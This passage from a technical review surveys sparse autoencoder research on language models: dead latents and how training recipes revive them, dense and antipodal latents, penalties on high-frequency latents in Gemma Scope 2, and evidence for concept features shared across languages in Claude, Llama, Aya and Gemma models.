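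Tightening the sparsity constraint gradually works because more latents are active early in training, so each has a chance to learn a useful direction before competition becomes severe. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues began with 4,096 active latents per token and reduced the number to 50 over the first 10% of training. When they used 50 from the start, some latents did not activate until halfway through. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of a run on 8 billion tokens.

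### Dead latents in open models

Researchers ran into this problem on open models before Anthropic reported it for Sonnet. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that in MLP dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to interpret, so there could be fewer live latents than neurons to explain. Early layers did better, and using separate encoder and decoder weights kept more latents alive.

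Llama Scope uses no loss to revive dead latents because they were "rarely an issue". As a guide during training, having about 10% of latents inactive over 100,000 tokens was considered satisfactory, with more allowed for wider dictionaries. The paper plots activation frequencies for the residual stream at three layers.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), five of whom had co-written Llama Scope, examined its dictionaries more widely in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Over 10 million tokens, they found far more dead latents in the dictionaries for attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs than in those for the residual stream. Attention outputs vary mostly within a smaller subspace, and many latents' random starting directions lie largely outside it. They found a strong correlation between this low dimensionality and dead latents but left the causal mechanism open.

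They also trained new TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B without a revival loss, varying width and the number of active latents. For the residual stream at layer 15, the dead shares were:

| Active latents per token | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| 128 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% |

The top row shows the same pattern as Sonnet, at widths hundreds of times smaller. The number of live latents grows from about 12,000 to 25,000, but only half as fast as the width. With 128 active latents, almost all latents stay live at every width tested.

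A larger share of latents died on attention outputs, but the remedies worked there too. With 32,768 latents, 50 of them active at a time, the auxiliary loss cut the number of dead latents from 16,144 to about 55. With 1 million latents, Wang and colleagues reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1% by initializing the latents in the subspace where activations vary most and using SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a latent only when it has a gradient. This initialization made little difference on the residual stream, where activations vary across most dimensions.

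*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 77.4% of latents were dead in a 16K dictionary trained on the layer 27 residual stream of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and 89.4% in a 49K one. Scoring latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation vector, reduced the share to 28.2% in the 16K dictionary. That left about 11,800 live latents, more than twice as many as in the standard 49K dictionary. These runs used only 50 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for each Gemma Scope dictionary, so some of the dead latents might have become active with longer training.

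In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues plot how often latents activate over about 20 million tokens, for dictionaries with up to 524K latents, but the main text doesn't give the share that are dead. They trained the dictionaries with a million latents on 16 billion tokens, twice as many as they used for the other wide dictionaries. Without a count of dead latents, there is no way to tell whether that was enough to keep most of the million alive.

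### The size of the counting sample

Llama Scope's 10% cannot be set beside Sonnet's 65%, because He and colleagues counted over a sample a hundred times smaller. If a latent activates independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never activates in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A latent that activates on average once per million tokens has a probability of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of appearing dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the probability is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

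Real text is less evenly mixed. A latent for an obscure town might activate ten times in one document and then not again for 10 million tokens. Its average rate is still one per million, but a sample of 10 million tokens contains only one such document on average, and the probability that it contains none is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. A rare latent can therefore appear dead even in the longer count. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that at low L0, latents classified as dead after a count over 1 million samples still activated occasionally.

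Counting activations over a short sample of tokens becomes less useful as dictionaries grow. In a Llama Scope dictionary with 32,768 latents and 50 active per token, the average latent activates about 150 times in 100,000 tokens, so the count misses only unusually rare ones. Sonnet's widest dictionary had 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token. If all 34 million had been alive and equally active, each would have activated less than once per 100,000 tokens on average, and Llama Scope's count would have classed at least 41% of them as dead.

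| Dictionary | Width | Countermeasures | Counted over | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1M, 4M, 34M | No revival term in the loss | 10M tokens | 2%, 35%, 65% |
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 2M | None | 10M tokens | Up to 90% |
| GPT-4 | 16M | Transposed start, auxiliary loss | 10M tokens | 7% |
| Llama Scope | 32K, 128K | Transposed start, gradual tightening, no revival loss | 100,000 tokens | About 10% considered satisfactory |
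| Llama 3.1 8B, attention output | 32K | Transposed start, then auxiliary loss as well | 10M tokens | 49%, then 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attention output | 1M | Transposed start, then subspace start and SparseAdam as well | 10M tokens | 87%, then under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 16K, 49K | Standard scoring | Not stated | 77%, 89% |

### The model or the training recipe

Wider dictionaries probably had more dead latents mostly because of how Anthropic trained them, rather than because Sonnet had run out of features for them to learn. The widest dictionary had about 22 million dead latents, yet it still appeared to lack latents for many of the London boroughs that Sonnet could list.

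The GPT-4 result suggests the same thing. OpenAI's dictionary was half as wide as Sonnet's widest but had more live latents, about 15 million compared with 12 million. According to He and colleagues, Sonnet's training already increased the L1 penalty gradually, but its published loss has no term for reviving dead latents. The subject models, sparsity rules and training budgets also differed, so this comparison can't show that an auxiliary loss would have revived Sonnet's latents. The Llama experiments are better controlled. At layer 15, with the width fixed at 65,536, the dead share was 61% or 0.4%, depending only on how many latents could be active.

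The share of dead latents still depends on the subject model. With that width and 32 active latents, Wang and colleagues used the same recipe at three layers and found 17% of latents dead at layer 7, 61% at layer 15 and 1% at layer 23. Dimensionality can't explain these differences, since the residual stream fills a similar share of its space at all three layers. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, but they used only one width, so their result doesn't show what happens at 34 million latents.

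A low dead share also doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. At the largest widths Wang and colleagues tested, the auxiliary loss left fewer dead latents than their subspace start did without SparseAdam, but reconstruction was worse. They conclude that the revived latents contributed little. Some of GPT-4's live latents may likewise contribute little, so the 7% figure is weaker evidence of broad coverage than it looks. An open dictionary with few dead latents wouldn't contradict Anthropic's 65% either, because that figure describes one training recipe at one layer of Sonnet.

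## Latents that activate on a large share of tokens

Dense latents are those active on more than 10% of tokens. They are unexpected if features are as rare as the superposition hypothesis assumes. Some are active on almost half of all tokens, while the average latent in a 16K Gemma Scope dictionary is active on 0.3%.

Most of the detailed evidence about dense latents comes from the open models GPT-2 small and Gemma 2. The closed-model evidence is mainly a short list that Anthropic later published for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

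### Early reports

Gao and colleagues suspected that a dictionary with a large number $k$ of active latents per token might learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance, instead of a sparse decomposition. It would then use those directions on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does. In GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions, such solutions began to appear at around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$, where the reconstruction error depended much less on width and the latents were noticeably harder to interpret. This result has little bearing on the published suites, because a dictionary with two thirds as many active latents as dimensions is hardly sparse.

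Gao and colleagues also found that a few dense latents recurred in dictionaries they trained in different ways for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens and activated more strongly towards the end of a passage. The next was active on about 35% and activated more strongly towards the beginning. A third had a large, nearly constant activation on the first token of a passage and small, apparently meaningless activations elsewhere. A fourth was active on about 20% of tokens, most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates. OpenAI published this analysis only for GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's dictionary contains the same latents.

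In the same month, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024* (2024) compared TopK and gated dictionaries with standard ones. Gated dictionaries compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and are trained with an L1 penalty. Lieberum and colleagues cite the update as one of the reports that TopK dictionaries have a cluster of latents that activate very frequently, while gated ones do not. Anthropic asked readers to treat the update's contents like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

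Lieberum and colleagues found the cluster of very frequent latents in their JumpReLU dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at every width from 16K to 524K. Feature splitting had therefore not broken up all of these latents, even in the widest dictionary.

### Training artifact or real signal

Differences between sparsity rules suggest that training creates dense latents. Of the usual rules, only the L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so it heavily penalizes latents that activate both strongly and often. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the method's developers guessed that switching to L1 would remove the very frequent latents, but the team had not tested this.

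Training can also produce dense latents when the activations have a constant offset. Simon and colleagues showed in their work on dead latents that a latent whose encoder happens to align with a large average activation starts out active on almost every token. It could stay that way while carrying little information about any particular token.

On the other hand, some information is useful on almost every token. For example, a model has to track its position in a sentence to predict a full stop, and it could store that position in the same direction on every token. A dictionary would then need frequent latents to reconstruct the activations well, and an L1 penalty that prevented them would suppress a real signal. The sensitivity to the sparsity rule is compatible with both explanations.

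### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested the two explanations by changing the activations and keeping the training method the same. They first trained a TopK dictionary on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens of public web text, and identified its dense latents. Then they removed the subspace spanned by those latents from every activation. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, this amounts to replacing each activation $x$ with

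$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x.$$

They trained a second dictionary on the altered activations. For comparison, they trained a third after removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents. If the training method produced dense latents regardless of the data, the latents should have returned in both dictionaries.

Almost no dense latents returned after the dense subspace was removed, whereas removing the ordinary latents' subspace had no such effect. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. Longer training did not get rid of dense latents, whose number stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps.

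The experiment shows that dense latents depend on particular directions in Gemma's activations, but not that the latents mean anything. A direction with a large constant offset could also produce dense latents, which would disappear if that direction were removed. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents closely aligned with the decoder bias, the fixed vector that a dictionary adds to every reconstruction. Some of these latents may mostly correct for an offset.

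The choice of layer also limits the experiment. Layer 25 is the last in Gemma 2 2B, and the last two layers have more dense latents than the middle ones, where the share is low and steady. Many of the dense latents at layer 25 relate to the next token's spelling or the model's confidence, so the results are weaker evidence about dense latents in middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues studied Sonnet.

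### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Suppose a model stores a value $t$ along a direction $d$. One latent with direction $d$ can activate at strength $t$ when $t$ is positive, and another with direction $-d$ can activate at strength $-t$ when $t$ is negative. If $t$ is positive half the time and rarely near zero, each latent is active on almost half of all tokens, and the two are never active together.

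Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent $i$ it is

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\left[\text{sim}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\right)\cdot \text{sim}\left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\right)\right],$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions. If both similarities are −0.95, their product is 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The link between density and antipodality held for TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries and for both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

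Gao and colleagues had noticed opposite latents in GPT-2 small but interpreted them differently. The rarer latent in each pair looked uninterpretable, and they conjectured that it cancelled spurious activations of the denser one, a sign of failed optimisation. Cancelling requires both latents to be active on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the full study, reports that most very frequent latents have an opposite with which they never co-occur. This supports the view that most pairs represent a single signed quantity. The two pairs that Gao and colleagues singled out, for first tokens and repetition, could still be exceptions, since the full study tested GPT-2 small at a different layer.

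### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in the 16K Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each. The last column shows whether they also have evidence that the latents affect the model's output.

| Class | Criterion | Evidence of an effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from a text boundary above 0.4 in size | None |
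| Context-binding | More than 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Steering |
| Entropy-regulating | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in ten directions that barely affect token scores | Ablation, for some |
| Initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character | Decoder weights |
| Part of speech | "Meaningful word" predicts activation with an AUC above 0.75 | None |
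| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the first component above 0.75 | None |

Some of these latents track position in the text. Sun and colleagues compared the activation along each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage, using over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and those that track position within the whole passage appeared throughout the model. One paragraph-tracking latent ignored line breaks used only for formatting, so it seems to follow actual paragraphs. OpenAI's two densest latents in GPT-2 small also tracked position, so position latents are the class with the best support across models.

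**Context-binding.** Some latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, but the topic they activate on changes from document to document. In one document, latent 7541 at layer 12 activated on facts about a casino, while its opposite latent activated on the search for a buyer. In another, one of the two activated on healthcare and the other on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair marks whichever idea is currently active and has no fixed meaning.

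To test this, they gave Gemma a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair was active. Gemma then continued the passage three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent, at twice the strength that latent had reached in the passage. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases or the second's, or marked it as unclear. Of the changes from the unsteered judgement, 81.5% went in the intended direction for one pair at layer 13, and 76.5% for one pair at layer 12. Both sets of phrases came from the same passage, so a general tendency to stay on topic can't explain these results.

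They also had the judge compare the continuations with phrases from other passages. Across the 11 best-performing pairs, the judge's answer was "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time with phrases from the same passage and 53% to 80% of the time with phrases from elsewhere. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble phrases about healthcare, whatever the latent represents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these latents might instead have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

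**Entropy-regulating.** A language model can lower its confidence by writing to directions in its residual stream that have almost no effect on next-token scores. The model rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly fixed length before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix to get the scores, so a larger component in those directions shrinks the rest of the vector. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and a perpendicular part that doesn't has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. After rescaling to length 1, the part that affects the scores has length 0.6, compared with 1 if the other part were absent. A gap of 5 between two tokens' scores would shrink to 3, which reduces the odds between them from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

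At layer 25, about 0.4% of latents met the criterion for this class. Three quarters of these were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Removing the information along some of these directions changed the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, far more than removing random latents did. Removing the pair with the largest effect lowered the entropy, and the change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed, which matches the mechanism in the example. Other latents in the class had a negligible effect, so alignment with these directions doesn't establish that a latent regulates confidence.

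**Initial letter.** These latents concern the first letter of the next token, whereas the spelling latents that Chanin and colleagues studied concern the current token. Latent 15287 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. The final layer has 114 latents of this kind, but only 21 are dense. Some of the others are narrower, such as one for tokens starting with "br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens. A dense signal can thus split into rarer latents even without a penalty on how often latents activate.

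No standard part-of-speech category predicted the latents well, so Sun and colleagues combined nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a group of "meaningful words". On about 200,000 tokens, this group predicted many early-layer latents with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they created the group after simpler categories fell short, it needs to be tested on another model.

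One antipodal pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, but has no obvious meaning. The other dense latents lie mostly outside the space spanned by the first five components. This counts against the simplest artifact explanation, that the dictionary learns dense latents just to copy the directions with the most variance.

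The six classes together account for fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Training also does little to separate dense signals that occur together, because any set of directions spanning the same subspace can reconstruct them. The workshop paper found that the dense subspace stayed the same across random seeds but the individual latents changed, so there is more reason to trust the subspace than the label on any one latent.

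### The densest latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) looked at the ten densest latents in the 30-million-latent transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues had used for Haiku. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, although they had often assumed that such latents were noise. Most of the interpretations were simple, such as content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence could end. The researchers had expected splitting to break up dense latents in such a wide dictionary. Because these had survived, they suspected that all ten had some interpretable role.

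The densest latent, which activates on content words, resembles one that Sun and colleagues found in earlier work, but the other nine have no clear counterpart there. Haiku's dense latents also don't form antipodal pairs. The two with the most opposed meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, have a similarity of only −0.14.

Anthropic attributes the missing pairs to the difference between the tools. A sparse autoencoder uses two opposite latents to represent both ends of one axis in the model's state. A transcoder latent represents a change that the model's MLPs make, and that change need not have an opposite. The absence of pairs in Haiku's transcoder therefore doesn't contradict the result on Gemma 2, and a fair test would need a sparse autoencoder trained on Haiku. The findings do match in that both models have some interpretable dense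 latents.

### Forbidding dense latents

Google took the opposite approach with the dictionaries for Gemma 3. A latent's frequency over a batch of $B$ tokens is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\left(z_i^{(b)} - \theta_i\right),$$

where $H$ is 1 if the pre-activation $z_i$ exceeds the threshold $\theta_i$ and 0 otherwise. The sum of $p_i$ over all latents is the average L0, so an ordinary L0 penalty charges the same for each activation whether the latent is rare or common. McDougall and colleagues kept a penalty on the total, which pulled L0 towards a target, and added a second one aimed at latents with a high $p_i$. The method for estimating slopes that trains JumpReLU thresholds also makes this penalty trainable. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they used it for every model in the suite.

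An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, according to a check of the residual-stream dictionaries over about 51 million tokens. In the dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, the more frequent latents scored slightly lower for interpretability. But the penalty had already removed the dense latents, so this result compares rare latents with moderately frequent ones and provides no direct evidence about the latents that Sun and colleagues studied.

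Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that a dictionary's average score can also hide dense latents that are hard to interpret. Judging from the counts of initial-letter latents, about 105 of the 16,384 latents at Gemma 2 2B's final layer are dense. They make up only 0.6% of the dictionary, so they hardly affect an average over latents. But each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so at least ten of them are active on a typical token. Smith and colleagues therefore explored weighting each latent's score by how often it activates.

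The penalty's success is consistent with the ablation experiment. Sun and colleagues showed that Gemma 2's activations contain directions that a dictionary represents with dense latents when no penalty discourages them. McDougall and colleagues showed that a dictionary for Gemma 3 doesn't need such latents. The penalty changes only the dictionary, so any dense signal remains in the model. The dictionary either represents that signal with other latents or fails to capture it.

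Suppose a signal $t$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two opposite latents normally represent it. If each may be active on only 10% of tokens, they can cover just the strongest values, those above 0.8 in size, which leaves $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the signal's variance unexplained. Covering every token would take at least ten latents. Each might combine the signal with a kind of text, such as "late in a news article" or "late in a computer program". These latents would activate less often and be easier to label, but they would hide that the model uses one direction for all of them. In Gemma Scope 2's skip transcoders, the linear connection that bypasses the latents could carry some of the dense signal instead.

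A commenter raised the same worry about *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025), which introduced an earlier form of the penalty. The commenter argued that splitting a dense subspace into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The developers replied that this was quite plausible. They had released the method as a proof of concept and did not claim it was better than standard training.

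Gemma Scope 2's evaluation has no matching dictionaries trained without the penalty, so it can't show how much of the dense latents' signal the dictionaries split among rarer latents and how much they lost. To find out, researchers could train two dictionaries on the same Gemma 3 activations, with the same width and L0, and apply the penalty to only one. They could then measure how well the penalised dictionary reconstructs activations within the subspace spanned by the other's dense latents. Good reconstruction would mean that rarer latents had taken over the signal, while poor reconstruction would mean that the penalty had pushed it into the reconstruction error. Until then, the older Gemma 2 dictionaries are better for finding counterparts to Haiku's dense latents, because the Gemma 3 ones exclude by design any latent that activates on more than 10% of tokens.

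## Concept features shared across languages

A latent that represents a concept, rather than specific words, should activate on that concept in every language the subject model can process. Anthropic reported latents like this in Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and researchers have found many in open models. Anthropic also reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does, but there is much less evidence for this from open models.

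### The claims about Sonnet and Haiku

Templeton and colleagues list multilingual features among their main findings on Sonnet but don't say how common these are. Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent from the widest dictionary. They ran Sonnet on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In all six languages, the bridge latent had a higher average activation than any other latent. Shared spelling can't explain this, because five of the languages use non-Latin scripts and the Vietnamese sentence translates the name instead of copying it.

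They call this "a basic check" on the latent's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it activates when its concept is present. They had found sensitivity hard to measure rigorously because doing so requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept. The check covers one latent at one layer, for a landmark famous enough to have articles in many languages. It shows that a latent in Sonnet can respond well to its concept across languages, but not that most concept latents do.

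Lindsey and colleagues studied how such latents work together in Haiku by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and drawing an attribution graph for each prompt. In all three graphs, latents for smallness and for antonyms led to latents for largeness, while other latents tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word. Of the 27 latents in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. Substituting latents taken from other English prompts changed the answer appropriately in each language, so Haiku does use the shared latents. But the counts come from one task and from groups already identified as multilingual, so they can't be used to estimate how much Haiku shares across languages in general.

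To measure overlap more broadly, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which latents were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in at least one, then compared this overlap with that of unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet.

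Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features" between languages as another model does. It doesn't specify the layer, the language pair, or whether the baseline was subtracted. Lindsey and colleagues describe the other model as smaller and less capable. It was probably the 18-layer transformer on which Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, since they trained cross-layer transcoders on both it and Haiku.

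### Why overlap needs a baseline

The measure that Lindsey and colleagues used is called intersection over union, or the Jaccard index. For two sets of active latents $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that a dictionary has these latents active on three short sentences:

| Sentence | Active latents |
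|---|---|
| "The bridge is closed." | bridge, closure, transport, short sentence, full stop, English |
| "Le pont est fermé." (the same in French) | bridge, closure, short sentence, full stop, French, masculine noun |
| "La soupe est froide." ("The soup is cold.") | soup, cold, short sentence, full stop, French, feminine noun |

The English sentence and its translation share four of their eight distinct latents, so their overlap is $4/8 = 0.50$. But two of those four, "short sentence" and "full stop", are unrelated to bridges. The English sentence also shares these two with the sentence about soup, so that overlap is $2/10 = 0.20$, and only the excess over 0.20 is evidence of shared meaning.

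Adding four dense latents that activate on all three sentences raises the overlap with the translation to $8/12 = 0.67$ and the overlap with the unrelated sentence to $6/14 = 0.43$. Taken alone, the higher overlap with the translation looks like more sharing, but the dictionary represents no more shared meaning, and the gap between the two overlaps has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.24. Two models can therefore differ in raw overlap just because one dictionary has more latents that activate on almost everything.

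Longer texts also raise the baseline if researchers count every latent that activates anywhere in them. If latents activate independently, and each has a probability $p$ of activating at least once in a text, the expected overlap between two unrelated texts is roughly $p/(2-p)$. For latents active on one token in a thousand, $p$ is about 1% in a sentence of 10 tokens and 18% in a paragraph of 200. The expected overlap for unrelated texts therefore rises from 0.005 to 0.10.

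In a September 2025 update, Anthropic reported that feature overlap between translations rises with text length. Stray activations might accumulate, or the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs, which are about equally long on average. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in matching paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. Both results suggest that the model builds up a fuller representation. They don't show how much stray activations contributed to the original trend, because comparing sentences of equal length holds that effect constant. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

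Overlap can also understate sharing. Lindsey and colleagues call the generalization they detect a lower bound, because feature splitting may produce two latents with the same role. If one activates in English and the other in French, the measure counts them as unrelated.

### Grammatical concepts in Llama 3 and Aya 23

Two months before the Haiku study, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether open models use the same latents for a grammatical concept in different languages. The study used two 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, Llama 3 and Aya 23. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, while the developers of Aya 23 designed it for 23 languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a dictionary on each model's residual stream at layer 16, the middle layer.

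They used annotated sentences in those 23 languages to train a separate linear probe for each concept in each language, such as past tense in Turkish. Then they estimated how much each latent contributed to a probe's output and kept the 32 most influential. For the same concept, the sets for different languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 latents, or 50% of all the latents in either set. One latent was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

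Brinkmann and colleagues used the overlap between the multilingual latents for different concepts as a baseline, rather than unrelated sentences. This overlap averaged 13.9%, but it was 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, which many languages mark on the same words. Comparing the 13.9% average with the 50% figure exaggerates the effect, because 50% is the top of a range. Clearer support comes from a test in which the researchers set every latent shared by at least two languages to zero. The average accuracy of Llama 3's probes fell to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it almost as far, to 64%.

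A probe can show that activations contain information but not whether the model uses it. Steering a single shared latent, however, often changed the tense, number or gender of a translation too, so at least some of these latents affect the output. Grammar may also be an easier case than the Golden Gate Bridge. Plurals and past tenses occur in nearly every paragraph, so even a narrow dictionary should have latents for them.

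### Parallel text in Gemma 3

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, comes closest to repeating the Haiku measurement on an open model. Karne ran Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences from news, children's and travel articles, in English, Russian and Serbian, and used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 16,384 latents at every layer. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a program can convert one to the other exactly, so the test could vary the script alone. Each sentence also had a paraphrase and an unrelated partner of similar length. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, Karne counted only the latents active on the last token of each sentence. The averages across all 62 layers were:

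| What differs | Sentences compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Script, wording, language and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

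If both sentences have the same number of active latents, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 56% of them. The share is about 23% for unrelated sentences. The overlap between English and the Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined towards the output, much as Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. The results held when Karne changed the dictionaries' width and L0. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead of using the last one, the comparisons kept the same order, but related and unrelated sentences no longer separated cleanly. Haiku's figures, which count latents across whole paragraphs, may have a similar problem.

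Karne then checked whether individual latents activate consistently on their concept, as Templeton and colleagues had done for the Golden Gate Bridge. The test used latents with labels describing content, such as "Olympic athletes", that had activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At layer 31, halfway through the model, these latents failed to activate on 9.2% of the English paraphrases, 13.7% of the original Russian sentences and 21.5% of the Serbian versions. At layer 53, the failure rates were 7.3% for the English paraphrases and 30.1% for the Serbian versions. The latents also failed 1.35 times as often on Serbian in Cyrillic as on the same sentences in Latin letters, even though the meaning was identical.

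The English and Russian rates are low partly because Karne chose latents that had already activated on another version of the sentence in those languages. The Serbian rates may be too high, because a latent counted as missing if it was inactive on the last token, even if it had activated earlier in the sentence. In some cases, a more general latent may also have activated instead. Even so, the middle-layer latents activated on almost four fifths of the Serbian sentences, although Serbian played no part in selecting them. Sonnet's bridge latent therefore seems typical in activating across languages, but it activated on all six sentences tested, which is probably better than average.

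Karne suggests that the failures vary with the amount of training text in each language. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. The test can't separate the effect of Gemma's training text from the effect of the text used to train the dictionaries.

### The antonym prompt in Llama 3.1

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the antonym experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It traces circuits through individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder latents. The 54 prompts asked for the opposite of each of six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages.

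The circuits contained neurons for the meaning of the word in any language, for the scale it belongs to, such as temperature, and for the language of the prompt. The neurons for word meanings were in the early and middle layers, and those for scales were only in the middle layers. Language neurons appeared throughout, with a large peak in the final layers. This resembles Haiku, where latents shared across languages do most of the computation before language-specific ones select the word.

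The study found no neuron that represented the antonym relation on every prompt, although the same method had found one for state capitals in another task. This is only a weak mismatch with Haiku, because Haiku's antonym group consists of several latents, and researchers train transcoders to find relations that are spread over many neurons. Every prompt also asked for an antonym, so the study had no contrasting prompts that could have helped it identify antonym neurons.

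### Sharing and model size

Anthropic based its claim about size on two models, which could differ in other ways. They may have learned from different mixtures of languages. Their dictionaries may also have differed in width, since Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. A wider dictionary might split a shared latent into one for each language, which would reduce the measured overlap.

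Whether the increase is "more than twice" also depends on the measure. Suppose overlap rises from 0.20 in a small model to 0.40 in a large one. If the two sets of latents are equal in size, the share of each set also found in the other less than doubles, from 33% to 57%. If unrelated text has an overlap of 0.10 in both models, the excess over that baseline triples, from 0.10 to 0.30.

Karne's study has the most relevant open data, because it covers Gemma 3 at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The overlaps followed the same pattern at all three sizes, and at each size the latents missed Serbian in Cyrillic more often than in Latin letters. Sharing between languages therefore doesn't require a very large model. But Karne used the smaller models to check that the pattern holds, not to measure whether sharing grows with model size, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's claim.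 Researchers testing that claim on these models would also have to account for dictionary width, because 16,384 latents give the smallest model many more latents per dimension than the largest.

Brinkmann and colleagues found largely similar overlap in Llama 3 and Aya 23, which are the same size but were trained on text with a very different balance of languages. This makes it less likely that language balance alone explains Haiku's advantage, at least for grammatical concepts.

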